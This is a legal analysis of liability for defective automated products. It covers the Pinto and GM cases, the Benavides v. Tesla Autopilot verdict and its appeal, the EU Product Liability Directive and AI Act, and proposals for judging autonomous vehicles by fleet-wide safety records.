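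The court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. Normal operation includes foreseeable misuse by owners, but failures from ordinary wear don't count. The government doesn't have to prove why the part fails. A significant number can be a small percentage, depending on how often similar parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The court sent the case back so that GM could try to show that the overloading was unforeseeable.

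This test does not depend on whether the truck has fewer crashes overall than other vehicles. In 1977 the same court found an unreasonable risk in a Cadillac steering part that usually broke at low speed, when serious injuries were unlikely. Consistent with this, Waymo carried out recalls over floods and roadworks even though nobody had been hurt and the cars' overall record was good.

### When a company knew and did nothing

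In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in rear-end crashes at low speeds. According to evidence at the trial, changes costing about $15 per car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 mph. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and discourage similar conduct. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

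In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for small cars, but its record was worse for fires after rear impacts. So a respectable overall safety record doesn't protect a company that knows of a particular weakness and could have fixed it cheaply.

Courts allow companies to weigh costs against safety, and the test for design defects practically requires it, but jurors may punish them for it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors descriptions of a carmaker that had declined to fix a dangerous defect. The jurors tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives it would save than against companies that hadn't. Placing a higher value on each life, which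 should make a company more careful, could also increase the damages.

This gives companies another reason not to study their failures, or at least not to write down what they find. But Viscusi's participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate as a jury, and the companies they judged were comparing lives with money. An operator that keeps its cars running in heavy rain because human drivers would injure more people is comparing one set of injuries with another. Jurors might find that easier to accept, though the study didn't test it.

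### Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for

*Benavides v. Tesla* is probably the closest a jury has come to deciding whether a company should have built in an abstention rule. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but didn't warn him about them or brake. It hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon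 Angulo was seriously injured.

Tesla's manual described the steering feature as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, had advised Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't respond. The plaintiffs' experts said that GM and Ford restricted their systems this way and that Tesla could have done the same. Bolado (2025) reports in *Expert Calls Tesla Autopilot Defective For Lack Of Geofencing* that one expert told the jury Autopilot was defective because it lacked geofencing, which uses a vehicle's location to control where a feature works.

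The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the car checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. After repeated warnings the system locked the driver out, but the driver could reset it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in three months, including once on the trip that ended in the crash.

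Tesla's strongest argument was that McGee might have crashed anyway. He accepted responsibility for watching the road, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would have been driving without it, and one of the plaintiffs' experts admitted that nobody could be certain what McGee would have done. The judge, Beth Bloom, left the question to the jury. A driver who has to steer is less likely to reach for a phone on the floor, and under Florida law a crash can have more than one legal cause. A jury deciding about one crash needs only to find what was more likely than not, while a rule for all drivers would need crash rates on such roads with and without Autopilot.

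Tesla's claims about average safety counted against it. The company argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash. She cited Elon Musk's statements that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers and would have saved about half a million people if everyone had it. A reasonable jury could conclude that such claims made that danger less obvious.

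In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Later that August, Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

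The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, supports Tesla's appeal. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: geofencing, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The groups say a carmaker could avoid such liability by offering no driver assistance at all, even though driver assistance makes most drivers safer. They also warn that jurors judge old designs with hindsight.

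These arguments are stronger for some of the features than for others. According to the brief, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a crash behind it. The brief gives no comparable example for geofencing, which would only keep Autopilot off roads that Tesla's manual already excludes. Hindsight is also less of a worry for geofencing, because Tesla received the safety board's advice before the crash. Geofencing could still do harm if Autopilot makes people drive more safely on rural roads, but Tesla would then have a reason to change the manual. The jury heard about all three features, so its verdict is little evidence of how it would have treated geofencing alone.

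Punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Bloom let the jury consider them because Tesla had been warned and could have geofenced Autopilot but didn't. A state appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025, calling the system state of the art. Bloom thought the evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done was stronger in *Benavides*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

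Even if Tesla remains liable, it may owe less. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in losses, but the business groups want it applied only to Tesla's share of about $42.6 million. That would limit the punitive award to $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages.

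### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has applied it yet. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and recalls or other action by safety authorities.

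The directive has no defense for products that are safer on average. A good safety record may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but someone told that a car can drive itself could reasonably expect it not to enter a closed lane. The injured person doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although showing that a simple restriction would have prevented the injury should help.

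A company that controls its product through software updates remains liable for defects caused by those updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, even if the product was safe when sold. The directive generally excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so a company can't use its own failure to look as an excuse. A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

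Under the directive, if a driver and a defective car together injure a bystander, the bystander can recover the full loss from the car's maker. On the facts the jury found in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed all of the $129 million in compensation under that rule, instead of a third of it. However, the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, to tell their customers about any known or foreseeable circumstances in which its intended use, or foreseeable misuse, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it performs for particular groups of people. The Act requires companies first to reduce risks through design as far as technically possible, so they can't simply warn customers about a hazard they could feasibly fix.

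These duties haven't taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. The required information goes to the business using the AI, not to the applicant or patient. But an employer who has read that its software often misjudges people with a certain accent will struggle to claim later that it didn't know.

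### Judging automated drivers by their overall record

Some scholars think the usual test for design defects works poorly for automated vehicles. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned in 2012 that after almost any crash, a lawyer could point to a software change that would have prevented it. If manufacturers had to pay for every such crash, they might abandon cars that would save many lives.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts should judge the driving of a fleet running the same software as a whole, because the fleet is in effect one driver. Under his proposal, a maker would not be liable for ordinary crashes if testing before sale shows that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and it adequately warns buyers of the remaining risk. It could disclose that risk by telling buyers what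 the car costs to insure. The maker would still be liable for some failures, such as malfunctions caused by programming bugs.

Such a rule is predictable, and it stops lawyers from inventing an alternative design after each crash. It makes sense for scattered errors, but it could remove most of the legal pressure to deal with conditions where the AI is known to fail. In the fog example, human drivers have 53 crashes per 100,000 trips, so the AI would pass Geistfeld's test with 26.5. Its crash rate in fog could be as high as 835 per 100,000 trips, more than four times the human rate there. An insurance premium wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it also reflects an average.

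Courts could instead apply the overall test only to errors that the company couldn't have predicted. For a known pattern of failure, they would compare the system with and without an abstention rule. To stop lawyers from defining a pattern around a single crash, courts could require the injured person to show that the company already had evidence of the pattern, or would have had it after a reasonable investigation.

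Sparse data would limit how finely courts could divide the record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each area's own crash record was reliable enough to receive only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate, and the average across areas received the rest. A record limited to low sun or flooded streets would contain even less data.

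William Widen and Philip Koopman object to relying on averages. They argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and that its manufacturer should be responsible when it drives negligently. A person who drives into a closed lane and hits a worker can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without a crash. This standard would treat victims alike whether a person or a computer was driving, and courts already know how to apply it. But companies would have to pay for mistakes that no careful person would make, and avoiding many that people make every day wouldn't reduce their liability. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a careful-driver standard with a concern for overall safety. It requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

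Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that, once automated vehicles are common enough, their manufacturers should pay for the injuries they cause, without proof of a defect. Victims would get compensation even for scattered errors, and companies would have a strong reason to find and fix failure regimes. But a company would pay only for its own cars' crashes, not for the fallback's. In the heavy-rain case, if fares didn't cover the cost of its cars' crashes, the company would save money by withdrawing them, even though human drivers would then cause more crashes. Charging companies only for harm beyond what the fallback would have caused would remove that incentive, but it would leave many victims uncompensated and require courts to know how often people crash in the same conditions.
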